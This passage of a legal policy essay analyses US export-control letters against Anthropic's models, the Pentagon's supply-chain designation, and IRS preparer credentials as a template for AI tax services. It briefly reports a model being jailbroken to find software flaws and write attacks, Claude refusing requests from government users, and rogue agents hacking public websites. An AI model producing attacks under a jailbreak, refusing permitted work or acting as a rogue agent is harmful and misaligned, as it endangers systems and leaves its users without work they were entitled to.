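Two weeks later the department began to relax the requirement. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick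 cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He kept the option of reimposing the requirement if the company fell short.

OpenAI accepted a similar limit without a public order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

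Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's first letter cited two sources of authority. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a department regulation that allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

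The Commerce Department had a much stronger legal basis than the IRS had in *Loving*, where the statute did not cover tax preparers at all. Congress plainly gave the department the power to license exports, along with a system for applying and for refusing applicants. The difficulty was that the department had to show that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5.

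An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export," which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. A "release" is a disclosure that reveals the technology, for example by letting an engineer study a design. Under these definitions, whether an AI company is exporting depends on the activity.

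| What the company does | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Sends a model's weights to a server in another country | Yes |
| Lets a foreign employee in the United States work with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Lets a customer abroad send prompts to a model on an American server | Not under the department's past advice |
| Lets a foreign national in the United States send prompts to the model | Only if answering them releases the technology |
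| Gives a foreign user instructions for building a controlled item | Possibly, because the answer may itself be technology |

Most of Anthropic's customers fall in the third and fourth rows, where the government's case is weakest. These customers receive answers and never see the model's weights, design or code. The department has said that cloud computing is a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that businesses have widely relied on and that were still on the department's website when the letter went out. The department also said in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology does not by itself release it.

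The rules on software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people can barely read. Engineers can sometimes recover the source from object code, slowly and imperfectly. The department's regulation still leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that if the possibility of laboriously extracting source code does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of laborious extraction should not make ordinary use of a model one either.

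Anthropic could also have pointed to the exemption in the export rules for technology that a company has already published. There was a deemed export only if letting the public use Fable 5 released the model's technology, and in that case Anthropic had arguably published the technology on June 9, three days before the letter. The government could answer that selling access falls short of publishing because customers accept terms limiting what they may do with the model, but it would then have to explain why the same access reveals enough to count as a release.

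It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" under the 2018 act, which defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify such an item. The Biden administration had written a rule to control the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

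Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let the department regulate remote access, as a sign that the department lacks this power today. But the appeals court warned in *Loving* that later lawmakers' beliefs can be a hazardous guide to what an earlier statute means. The department's advisory opinions are better evidence because they record how officials read the rules before they had a reason to stretch them.

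Both provisions Lutnick cited have limits. A regulation about the intelligence services of a few hostile countries is a poor basis for a rule that also binds a paralegal in Toronto. Section 4817 covers technologies identified as emerging or foundational through an interagency process that includes public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but a challenger relying on section 4817 would ask when the government had identified these two models. The department could reply that it asked for comments in 2018 on controlling AI as a category, but that falls short of identifying a technology within the category.

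### The best replies for the government

The government's most practical argument concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, copied abilities from its models this way. If enough answers amount to a copy, selling answers begins to look like handing over the technology a piece at a time.

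The possibility of extraction would be a good argument for requiring a license to sell access in bulk or to a laboratory known for copying. It does not support a ban on every foreign user, since almost none of them send enough questions to copy anything. The argument also depends on counting a possible extraction as a release, which contradicts the department's treatment of object code.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a theory that avoids the problem of release. A model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop an item that the export rules already cover. The company would clearly have released the answer, because the user can read it. The theory applies most clearly to the danger that worried officials, since a model that writes a working attack on a computer system may produce something export law already regulates.

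But the June letter controlled the models and did not mention individual answers or the items those answers might help someone build. If it had instead required a license for dangerous answers, Anthropic could have complied by blocking them for foreign users, and it would have had no reason to stop a French student from asking for help with an essay.

The government would ask courts to defer to it on national security, but since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what "export" and "release" mean. Deference would help the department more on factual questions, such as whether foreign intelligence services were likely to use Fable 5 for hacking. Mayer Brown thinks public reporting gave that concern some basis. The major questions doctrine may also carry less weight here, since the three dissenters in the tariff case would not apply it to foreign affairs.

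Another statute would probably not have worked better. The Treasury Department enforces sanctions under the emergency law at issue in the tariff case, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But that law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. It also has no direct counterpart to the is-informed letter.

The letter was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights, if the department could show that the weights were covered technology. It was probably unlawful as applied to ordinary customers.

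### The lawsuit over the letter

The only known court challenge to the letter came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and is an Anthropic customer. It sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion had employees in Canada and said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. It asked the judge to vacate the directive and planned to seek an injunction. In its complaint in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company argued that the department had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 act and the emergency law, and that the models' answers were protected informational materials.

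The government restored access a week after Legion filed. Legion had dropped the case by the end of July, and the judge never ruled on whether using a model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". As of December 2026, no court has ruled on that question.

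Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. A defendant cannot always end a case by stopping the challenged conduct, because it could resume after the case is dismissed. Courts usually require it to be clear that the conduct will not recur, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. But Legion was a small company whose service had been restored, so it had little reason to pay lawyers to pursue the case on principle.

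Legion might also have lost on this question. In a dispute over arms exports, the State Department told a company during its appeal that the department would end its policy of refusing the company's license applications. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. The company could again be granted licenses, but the case left no ruling that later exporters could use.

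### The Pentagon's refusal to buy

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did produce rulings, because the Pentagon kept defending its actions. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. The department then formally applied the label under two statutes, so Anthropic's challenges went to two courts.

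Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under one of the statutes on August 27, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and she saw no sign that Anthropic, which was openly arguing over a contract, was planning any. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum. The day after the department completed the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

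A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other statute. That statute refers to the risk that "any person", a broader phrase than "adversary", may manipulate a system to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the limits Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the department could not be sure Claude would perform in a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

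The two judges also weighed similar facts differently. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin gave this little weight because the agency had been using the commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. She also found that the restrictions on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

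On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

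Even if the panel's ruling stands, it gives the government no power to license AI. The exclusion stops the department from buying Claude and stops contractors from using it on the department's work. Anthropic may still sell Claude to everyone else, and those contractors may still use it for their other customers. The government can choose its software suppliers much as a private company can, and both sides accepted this. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs.

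Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond deciding what the government itself would buy. Under the order, a company that made tents for the Army could not have used Claude to do its payroll. The order used the government's purchases to control unrelated private sales, so it was nearly a ban on Claude for every company with a military contract. The government conceded in court that no statute authorized the order. Anthropic had estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

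The difference between buying and licensing also limits how much the D.C. Circuit's deference would help the Commerce Department. When the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. A court reviewing a Commerce order that stops a law firm or a hospital from using a model would not be choosing the military's supplier.

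### A license without a statute, or a lawful emergency measure

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has, through several steps, built a de facto licensing system in which the government sets the standard a model must meet, decides which organizations get it early, and approves the date of its general release. OpenAI could in theory refuse, but it had seen the government force a competitor's best products off the market two weeks earlier.

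Kessler's testimony supports this reading more strongly than any of the administration's written policies. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the process, a warning that makes participation hard to call voluntary.

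The secrecy makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner, who wrote both the center's article and the October one on the framework's open questions, imagines the White House giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back one company's product while letting a competitor release its own. He offers no evidence that either has happened. But the administration's fight with Anthropic over military contracts gave people reason to wonder why that company received the first export letter, and outsiders could not check because the government did not publish its reasons.

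Officials can make a serious case for the opposite reading. Congress wrote the 2018 act broadly because dangerous technology can appear faster than an agency can write a rule. In June the department had a report that people could jailbreak a new model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. It acted within days, limited its order to two models, negotiated safeguards and lifted the order in less than three weeks. Taking public comment first would have given anyone who wanted to misuse the jailbreak months to do it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

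Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It said the letter did not meet that standard.

The case for an emergency power is strongest in the first few days and for foreign users in hostile countries, and it weakens as the control becomes routine. An emergency cannot justify a standing requirement that the government approve each new model, and the export statute does not authorize one, because it gives the department no authority over ordinary sales to Americans at home. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic had no quick way to distinguish them from foreigners. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a letter with the same wording would not affect American customers, and the government would need some other power to delay a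 domestic release.

The department could also give its controls a firmer legal basis without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it could use 0Y521, a category in the export rules for newly identified technologies, to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies could then see in advance which models needed a license, and a court would have a public rule to review. Kessler did not sound eager to do this. When asked whether Congress should review the agency's policies before funding more enforcement, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

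### Why courts may never decide

This kind of control can last for years without a court ruling because each party that could sue has a good reason not to. A developer loses sales every day it waits to release a new model, and a lawsuit takes at least months. Negotiating is faster, and it is safer because the developer will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. The government can also lift the restriction before a ruling if it expects to lose.

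Requests are even harder to challenge than letters. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it could describe the decision as its own, so customers had no order to challenge in court. The Supreme Court has held that officials may not use threats of enforcement to coerce private parties into suppressing speech. A developer could invoke that principle and cite Kessler's testimony as evidence of a threat. It would still have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is protected speech and that it had given in to pressure. The developer would find the second point awkward to argue after publicly thanking the government for its cooperation.

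The 2018 act also makes the department's export decisions harder to challenge in court. It exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets people challenge arbitrary or unauthorized agency actions. Judge Lin relied on that law for much of her ruling against the Pentagon. Someone challenging an export letter would usually have to show that officials had acted entirely outside their powers or had violated the Constitution, and judges rarely find either. A customer could seek money instead, so that the case would survive the letter's withdrawal, but the government is immune from most such claims.

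Getting a ruling would therefore probably require a developer to keep its best model off the market while it litigated. Anthropic had already sued the Pentagon in two courts when the June letter arrived, but it chose to negotiate over the letter. Fable 5 was back on sale on July 1.

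## Voluntary government credentials compared with a mandatory license

An agency that cannot require a license can still offer a voluntary credential. The IRS did this in June 2014, less than five months after the appeals court ruled against its mandatory license for tax preparers in *Loving*. Its Annual Filing Season Program kept classes and a test from that license, but anyone could still prepare returns without them. The program still runs, and preparers who want a credential for the 2027 filing season must finish their classes by December 31, 2026, according to the IRS (2026).

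### What the IRS asks for and what it gives

The IRS's *Annual Filing Season Program* (Revenue Procedure 2014-42, 2014) requires participating preparers without a professional credential to take 18 hours of classes a year, made up of ten hours on federal tax law, two on ethics and a six-hour refresher course on recent changes. The refresher ends with a test of at least 100 questions, and participants need 70 percent to pass. People who passed the exam under the 2011 rule, or a state exam on federal tax, can skip the refresher and take 15 hours of classes instead of 18. Participants must also hold a PTIN, be up to date on their own taxes and agree to follow the Circular 230 rules on practice before the IRS.

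The company that teaches the refresher course also gives the test, and the questions come from the course. Passing is therefore better evidence of following the course than of being able to prepare a return correctly.

In exchange, the IRS issues a "Record of Completion" that lasts one calendar year, and it lists the holder in a public online directory. Holders may also represent a client when the IRS audits a return they prepared and signed, if they had a record when they signed it and have one when they represent the client. They may not take the case to an appeals officer or deal with the revenue officers who collect tax.

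For decades, any preparer could represent a client in this limited way. The IRS turned that right into an incentive to join the program by withdrawing it from everyone who stayed out, starting with returns signed in 2016.

Holders may not describe themselves as "certified", "enrolled" or "licensed", or suggest that the IRS endorses them. If a holder breaks the rules, the IRS can revoke the record after giving written reasons and 30 days to protest.

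### The accountants' lawsuit

The American Institute of CPAs had supported the compulsory license, but it sued to stop the voluntary program. It argued that the IRS was evading *Loving* by teaching and testing preparers on the law of tax returns when it had no power over return preparation. The institute also feared that the new record would confuse customers and lead them to hire someone with a few hours of classes instead of a CPA.

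The courts spent four years deciding whether the institute could sue. A trial judge dismissed the case in October 2014 because he saw no actual or imminent harm to its members. According to Justia's summary of *American Institute of Certified Public Accountants v. IRS* (2015), the appeals court disagreed because the program would expose CPAs to more competition. The trial court dismissed the case again in 2016, reasoning that Congress had written section 330 to protect taxpayers and that CPAs trying to avoid competition were on a "collision course" with that purpose.

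The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision too, in *American Institute of Certified Public Accountants v. Internal Revenue Service* (2018). Many CPAs employ preparers who have no credential. When one of those employees joins the program, Circular 230 makes the CPA responsible for seeing that the employee follows its rules, and the IRS can discipline a CPA who neglects this. That burden was enough to let the institute sue.

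The institute then lost on the merits. The judges held that section 330 authorized the program because the program regulates people who represent clients in audits, which is practice before the IRS. Participants agree to follow Circular 230 only when they represent someone, not when they fill in a return. The IRS may teach them about returns because a person who defends a return in an audit needs to understand it. The program did not revive the 2011 license, since preparers who don't participate can still prepare returns for pay.

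The IRS had also relied on the tax commissioner's general power to administer the tax laws. The court said this power gave the agency no new authority over preparers but did let it publish the directory. The court also addressed the risk of confusion, noting that users could filter the directory by type of credential and that the IRS linked to an explanation of each.

The IRS had created the program without taking public comment, and whether it could do so was a closer question. The majority held that it could, because the program only interpreted the word "competency" in section 330 and did not bind anyone who chose not to join. Judge Thomas Griffith dissented on this point, arguing that the program did bind people who had not joined, because it imposed duties on supervisors and exposed other preparers to penalties if they represented clients as they used to.

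Griffith had the better argument. The majority let the institute sue because it found that the program gave supervisors new responsibilities, but it excused the lack of public comment by saying that supervisors faced no new requirement. An agency that takes away an existing right in order to offer it as a reward should expect the same objection. After *Mann Construction*, taking public comment first is safer.

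The institute now endorses the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, which would set minimum requirements for preparers. It applauded when the Senate passed the bill without objection (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Applauds Unanimous Senate Passage on Taxpayer Assistance Legislation*). The House had not acted by October 2 (Erb, 2026, *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*). The institute's two positions are commercially consistent, because a voluntary record helps uncredentialed preparers compete with CPAs, while a compulsory minimum raises those preparers' costs.

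The 2018 ruling would only partly support an IRS credential for AI tax services. The court looked for statutory authority even though the program was voluntary, and found it in the power over representatives, which does not cover companies that sell software. The IRS would have a better argument for publishing facts that it already collects lawfully, such as each product's results on the test returns required for access to electronic filing. A seller whose rival gained a credential could sue as a competitor, as the CPAs did.

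### How many preparers take part

The Government Accountability Office's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) gives the latest counts from the IRS's preparer office, which are for December 2025. The IRS designed the program for preparers without a professional credential. After eleven years, 55,619 of these 574,925 preparers had joined, or 9.7 percent.

The IRS's *Return Preparer Office federal tax return preparer statistics* (2025) list 73,454 Records of Completion among 831,932 people with a PTIN in August 2025, or 8.8 percent. That share includes people who already held a stronger credential. According to GAO's figures, 17,836 of the records, nearly a quarter, belonged to lawyers, accountants and enrolled agents.

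The nearly 100,000 people who signed up for the IRS's earlier exam expected it to become compulsory, but people joining the voluntary program have never faced that prospect.

### What two states' rules show about accuracy

Oregon has required tax preparers to hold a state license since 1973. California began regulating them a year later, requiring classes and registration but no state exam. In *Tax Preparers* (2008), GAO used this difference to look for an effect on federal returns.

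The IRS had drawn a random sample of individual returns for 2001 and audited most of them. GAO counted a return as accurate if the audit changed the tax by less than $100 in either direction. It then compared each state with the rest of the country, adjusting for other factors likely to affect accuracy.

| | Oregon | California | IRS program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Classes before starting | 80 hours | 60 hours | 18 hours |
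| Classes each later year | 30 hours | 20 hours | 18 hours |
| Exam | State exam, which 54 percent passed | No state exam | Test given by the course provider |
| Supervision | By a senior license holder, CPA or lawyer | None required | None required |
| Returns compared with other states | More accurate | Less accurate | Not studied |

In *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, his Senate testimony for GAO, McTigue (2014) reported that the odds that a paid preparer's return was accurate were 72 percent higher in Oregon than for comparable returns in other states. If half of the comparable returns were accurate, odds 72 percent higher would mean that about 63 percent were accurate in Oregon.

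Auditors' corrections to the average Oregon return were about $250 smaller than their corrections to the average return elsewhere, a difference of more than $390 million across the state's 1.56 million filers. GAO estimated that the license cost about $6 million a year, including the time preparers spent in class. The license would have paid for itself if it caused only 2 percent of the difference.

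It is uncertain whether the license caused even that much. The $250 figure includes returns that people prepared themselves, which a license for paid preparers does not directly affect. GAO could not compare Oregon before and after the license was introduced, and could not rule out that more of Oregon's preparers were lawyers or accountants. Some states with no rules for preparers also did better than the national average. GAO concluded that the results were consistent with an effect from the license but did not prove one. Its $6 million estimate also leaves out any rise in prices from an exam that nearly half the applicants fail.

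California's experience gives little support for a credential based on classes. The state required far more hours than the IRS program does, yet its returns were still less accurate than those in other states. Oregon's exam may have made the difference there by keeping out people who could not do the work, but Oregon may also have differed in some other way, and a comparison of two states cannot settle that. GAO advised Congress that any national law should require an evaluation of whether it worked.

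### What undercover customers found

GAO sent investigators to 19 tax offices in early 2014. It chose the offices at random from chains with at least ten locations, all in one metropolitan area of a state that did not regulate preparers. Some posed as a waitress and others as a mechanic. GAO had worked out the correct returns in advance with Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

Two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. One calculated a refund that was $52 too low, and the other 16 calculated refunds that were too high by $17 to $3,718. Twelve left out income such as cash tips. In ten visits, the customer had a child who might seem to qualify for the earned income tax credit but did not, and three preparers claimed the child anyway.

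Nineteen visits without a comparison group cannot show how common such errors are or whether a license would prevent them. The direction of the errors is more informative than their number, because a customer whose refund is $3,000 too large is pleased and learns of the error only if the IRS finds it. Customers therefore have little reason to leave a careless preparer, and a preparer who advertises accuracy may in effect be promising them a smaller refund.

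The newest undercover study, published in March 2026 by the nonprofit Center for Taxpayer Rights, covered independent preparers. Its principal author was Nina Olson, who as National Taxpayer Advocate told Congress in 2005 that the IRS had no authority to license preparers. According to Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers*, local legal clinics and nonprofits in six states sent testers, mostly to small offices, during the 2025 filing season. The testers used three stories that involve common sources of error: an unmarried couple with two children, a household of two adults and a young child, and a worker who also ran a business from home.

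The testers made 53 visits and received 25 returns. Leddy reports in *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers* that nine of the eleven returns for the unmarried couple were wrong, as were all eight for the home business. Every return for the third household was also wrong. Some preparers invented deductions, and many did not ask who lived in the home or whether the customer had other income.

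The results probably overstate how often such preparers get returns wrong. In the 28 visits that produced no return, the preparer usually refused because the tester lacked a child's Social Security card. The completed returns therefore came disproportionately from preparers willing to go ahead without the card, who may have been less careful. The center also chose situations that people often get wrong. Oregon was one of the six states, but with about nine visits per state, the study was too small to show whether Oregon's license helped.

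Four of the 25 returns lacked the preparer's number, although federal law already required it. A license would face the same problem, because preparers who ignore that requirement may also refuse to take an exam. Enforcement has been weak. The Tax Adviser's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* cites IRS data on $66.5 million in penalties against uncredentialed preparers for 2018 through 2021. By January 2025, the IRS had collected less than a fifth of that amount.

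None of these studies tests the voluntary program. GAO's visits and its comparison of states came before the program began, and Olson's group sought out preparers who had not joined. It is still unknown whether preparers with a Record of Completion prepare better returns.

### Whether the tax code is to blame

Opponents of licensing argue that preparers make mistakes because the tax code is too complicated, and that a test would not make it simpler. Their best evidence comes from audit figures that supporters of licensing also cite. In audits of returns for 2006 through 2009, GAO found errors in 60 percent of those from paid preparers, which is the figure supporters emphasize. It also found errors in 50 percent of those that taxpayers prepared themselves, even though taxpayers know their own circumstances and sign under penalty of perjury.

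The ten-point gap is weak evidence that paying for help makes a return worse, because people with harder returns are more likely to hire someone. McTigue reported that 63 percent of taxpayers who itemized deductions used a preparer, compared with 53 percent of those who took the standard deduction.

Uncredentialed preparers accounted for over 94 percent of the dollars that the IRS adjusted in earned income tax credit claims for 2021, according to The Tax Adviser. The Taxpayer Advocate Service notes that these preparers disproportionately serve lower-income taxpayers, the group the credit is for. The 94 percent figure has the same weakness, because nobody can tell whether it is high without knowing what share of all claims for the credit these preparers prepared.

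Complexity does explain some of the errors. All the preparers who completed a return for the household with two adults and a young child mistakenly treated the child as a "qualifying child" when the law called for "qualifying relative". If every preparer misapplies a rule, the rule is probably too hard for the people who have to use it. Congress could simplify it, which would also help people who do their own taxes, whom a preparer license would not affect.

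Other errors had little to do with complexity, such as leaving out cash tips, which are taxable. In 2008 the Treasury's inspector general sent auditors to 28 tax offices, which prepared 17 incorrect returns. Six of these contained willful or reckless misstatements, according to the Journal of Accountancy. GAO reported in 2026 that, in audits of 2009 to 2011 returns, uncredentialed preparers made more errors on refundable credits than trained volunteers did. Both groups worked under the same tax code, although the volunteers can turn away complicated cases.

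The tax code's complexity is also a reason to test paid preparers. An exam can identify preparers who do not know the rules on children, but not those who know the rules and invent deductions to please customers.

### Who or what an AI credential should test

The Tax Institute at H&R Block (2014) recommended voluntary standards for tax preparers until Congress acted, and a working group on standards for tax software. AI has made software standards more pressing, but the IRS program is a poor template for them because it was written for human preparers.

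A person who passes a test in November will know much the same things in April, but a company can replace the model behind its tax service overnight while customers see the same name and screen. If the credential belongs to the company, it may soon be based on a test of a product that no longer exists. If it belongs to one version of the product, the company must have the product retested after each change and may put off fixing a known mistake to avoid another test.

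An agency could test each major version for accuracy and review the company once a year on matters that change slowly, such as how it protects data, handles complaints and corrects past errors. Small fixes would need only a notice to the agency and a rerun of the automated part of the test.

The test should cover the whole product, because a capable model can still give wrong answers from old information. An AI with last year's tax tables would fail, as the outdated program in the IRS's 1985 ruling did, no matter how well its underlying model scored on general tests.

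The undercover studies also suggest testing whether the AI asks customers for missing facts. Preparers went wrong largely because they did not ask about cash income or who lived in the home. A test that gives the AI every fact and checks its arithmetic would not detect this failure. The examiner should play a customer who mentions cash tips only if asked. The test returns that the IRS uses for electronic filing cannot test this because they are meant to check the finished return.

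### How often to test, and how strictly

The IRS renews its record every year because tax law changes every year. Annual renewal would also suit an AI tax service, as long as the agency tests any new model released between renewals. Software is much cheaper to retest than people, so the agency could ask far more questions. A product that makes no mistakes on 100 questions could still have a true error rate of about 3 percent, while one that makes no mistakes on 10,000 is very unlikely to have a rate above 0.03 percent.

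The pass mark for an AI product would have to be much higher than 70 percent. Human preparers make different mistakes from one another, and each serves a limited number of clients. An AI product is likely to repeat a mistake for every customer in the same situation, so one misread rule could affect many returns before anyone noticed.

A test for AI also has to stay secret, because developers train models on enormous quantities of text and a published exam would soon be included, even if no one meant to cheat. The agency would need to write new questions for each round of testing and keep them from the companies. It should not copy the IRS's practice of letting the course provider give the test.

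### What the holder gains and what customers see

The IRS could reward preparers with the right to represent clients in an audit, but it cannot offer that to an AI service. It could offer the service a directory listing and perhaps faster technical help with electronic filing.

A bigger reward would attract more companies but would be harder to defend in court. A credential that a company needs to stay in business is a license, whatever its name, as the preparer's number was under the 2011 rule. A program can also stop being voluntary without any formal reward, as happened in 2026 when AI developers joined the White House's review of frontier models knowing that the Commerce Department could restrict their products.

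A credential can affect customers' choices only if they understand it. The IRS was right to forbid the word "certified", since it had not certified anyone's work, but "Record of Completion" gives a customer almost no information. The directory explains the term only to people who look there. CTEC, the body that registers preparers in California, has campaigned for public attention, and in a 2026 survey 51 percent of Los Angeles respondents were familiar with it. According to CTEC, 77 percent said they would probably verify a preparer before filing. That figure probably overstates how many people check, because it measures intentions and comes from a survey about CTEC's own campaign.

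An AI service could show its credential on the screen where the customer uses it, with a link to the agency's record so a copied seal would be easy to detect. A useful notice might read: "Tested on 2026 individual returns. Wrong refund in 2 of 10,000 cases." The notice would also name the version tested and disappear when the company replaced that version. Showing the error rate would give a company with a passing score a reason to improve.

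### When only the careful enroll

The biggest weakness of a voluntary credential is that the people who most need it are the least likely to seek it. A tax preparer who already studies each year's changes gives up little by taking the course, but one who guesses at the rules has to spend 18 hours on classes, pass a test and accept new duties for a credential that few customers ask about.

This also makes the credential's success hard to measure. Suppose 10 percent of preparers are careful and get 20 percent of their returns wrong, while the rest get 60 percent wrong. If only the careful ones enroll, credential holders will have a third of everyone else's error rate, even if they learned nothing from the course. If all preparers have the same number of customers, 56 percent of all returns will be wrong, the same as before.

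The overall error rate falls only if customers switch to credential holders. If one in five customers of the careless preparers did so, it would fall to about 49 percent. A compulsory exam doesn't depend on customers switching, because it bars people who fail from working legally. An agency could find out whether its course teaches anything by offering free places by lottery and comparing the returns prepared by the winners and losers. The IRS could do this now, since it already receives both groups' returns.

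A voluntary credential could cover most customers more easily for AI services than for tax preparers, because fewer sellers would have to enroll. Hundreds of thousands of people prepare returns, but a few companies sell most of the tax software. Large companies can also spread the cost of testing over millions of users.

General chatbots would be the hardest to bring into a voluntary credential program. Their developers say they sell a general tool, and applying for a credential in tax preparation would help the IRS show that a developer is a tax return preparer under the 1985 ruling and can owe penalties for negligence. A lawyer would probably advise the developer not to apply, however accurate the chatbot's answers were.

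A voluntary credential also depends on customers wanting what it measures. They may want it for an AI that reads scans, because patients want the right diagnosis. This is less certain for an AI that prepares tax returns, since a customer may prefer a bigger refund and the Treasury bears the loss. Customers have almost no reason to want it when an AI mainly hurts strangers, as the rogue agents that hacked into public websites did.

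## Liability and case-by-case enforcement as a substitute for licensing

Even if a careless provider ignores a voluntary credential, the government can fine it, a court can close it, and people it hurt can sue. The Trump administration prefers this approach for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Tax preparation is a good test of that claim because penalties are the IRS's main tool against bad preparers.

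### Penalties and private suits in tax

Section 6694 of the tax code penalizes a paid preparer whose work understates a client's tax. If the preparer took an unreasonable position and knew or should have known of it, the penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half the fee for that return. If the preparer was willful or reckless, it is the greater of $5,000 or 75 percent of the fee. Congress set the two dollar amounts in 2007 and does not adjust them for inflation. A preparer who acted in good faith and had reasonable cause for the mistake can avoid the smaller penalty.

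The 1985 ruling that treated a software seller as a preparer applied an older version of this section, which based the penalty on negligence. Under the current wording, the IRS and an AI company would have to argue over what the company should have known about one return among a million. The Treasury's rules for ordinary firms suggest an answer. A firm generally owes the penalty for an employee's error only if its managers knew of the error or its review procedures were inadequate or ignored. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of a review procedure is testing the product before release.

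A separate penalty, now more than $600 for each failure, applies to preparers who claim certain credits without asking the required questions and keeping records of the answers. Undercover customers keep finding this failure. It is unsettled whether the duty binds a company whose customers prepare their own returns with its software.

Customers can also sue a careless preparer for negligence under state law. They can usually recover IRS penalties and the cost of correcting the return, but not the tax, because they owed that anyway. A customer whose inflated refund goes unnoticed has lost nothing and has no reason to sue. Private suits therefore do little about errors that cost only the Treasury.

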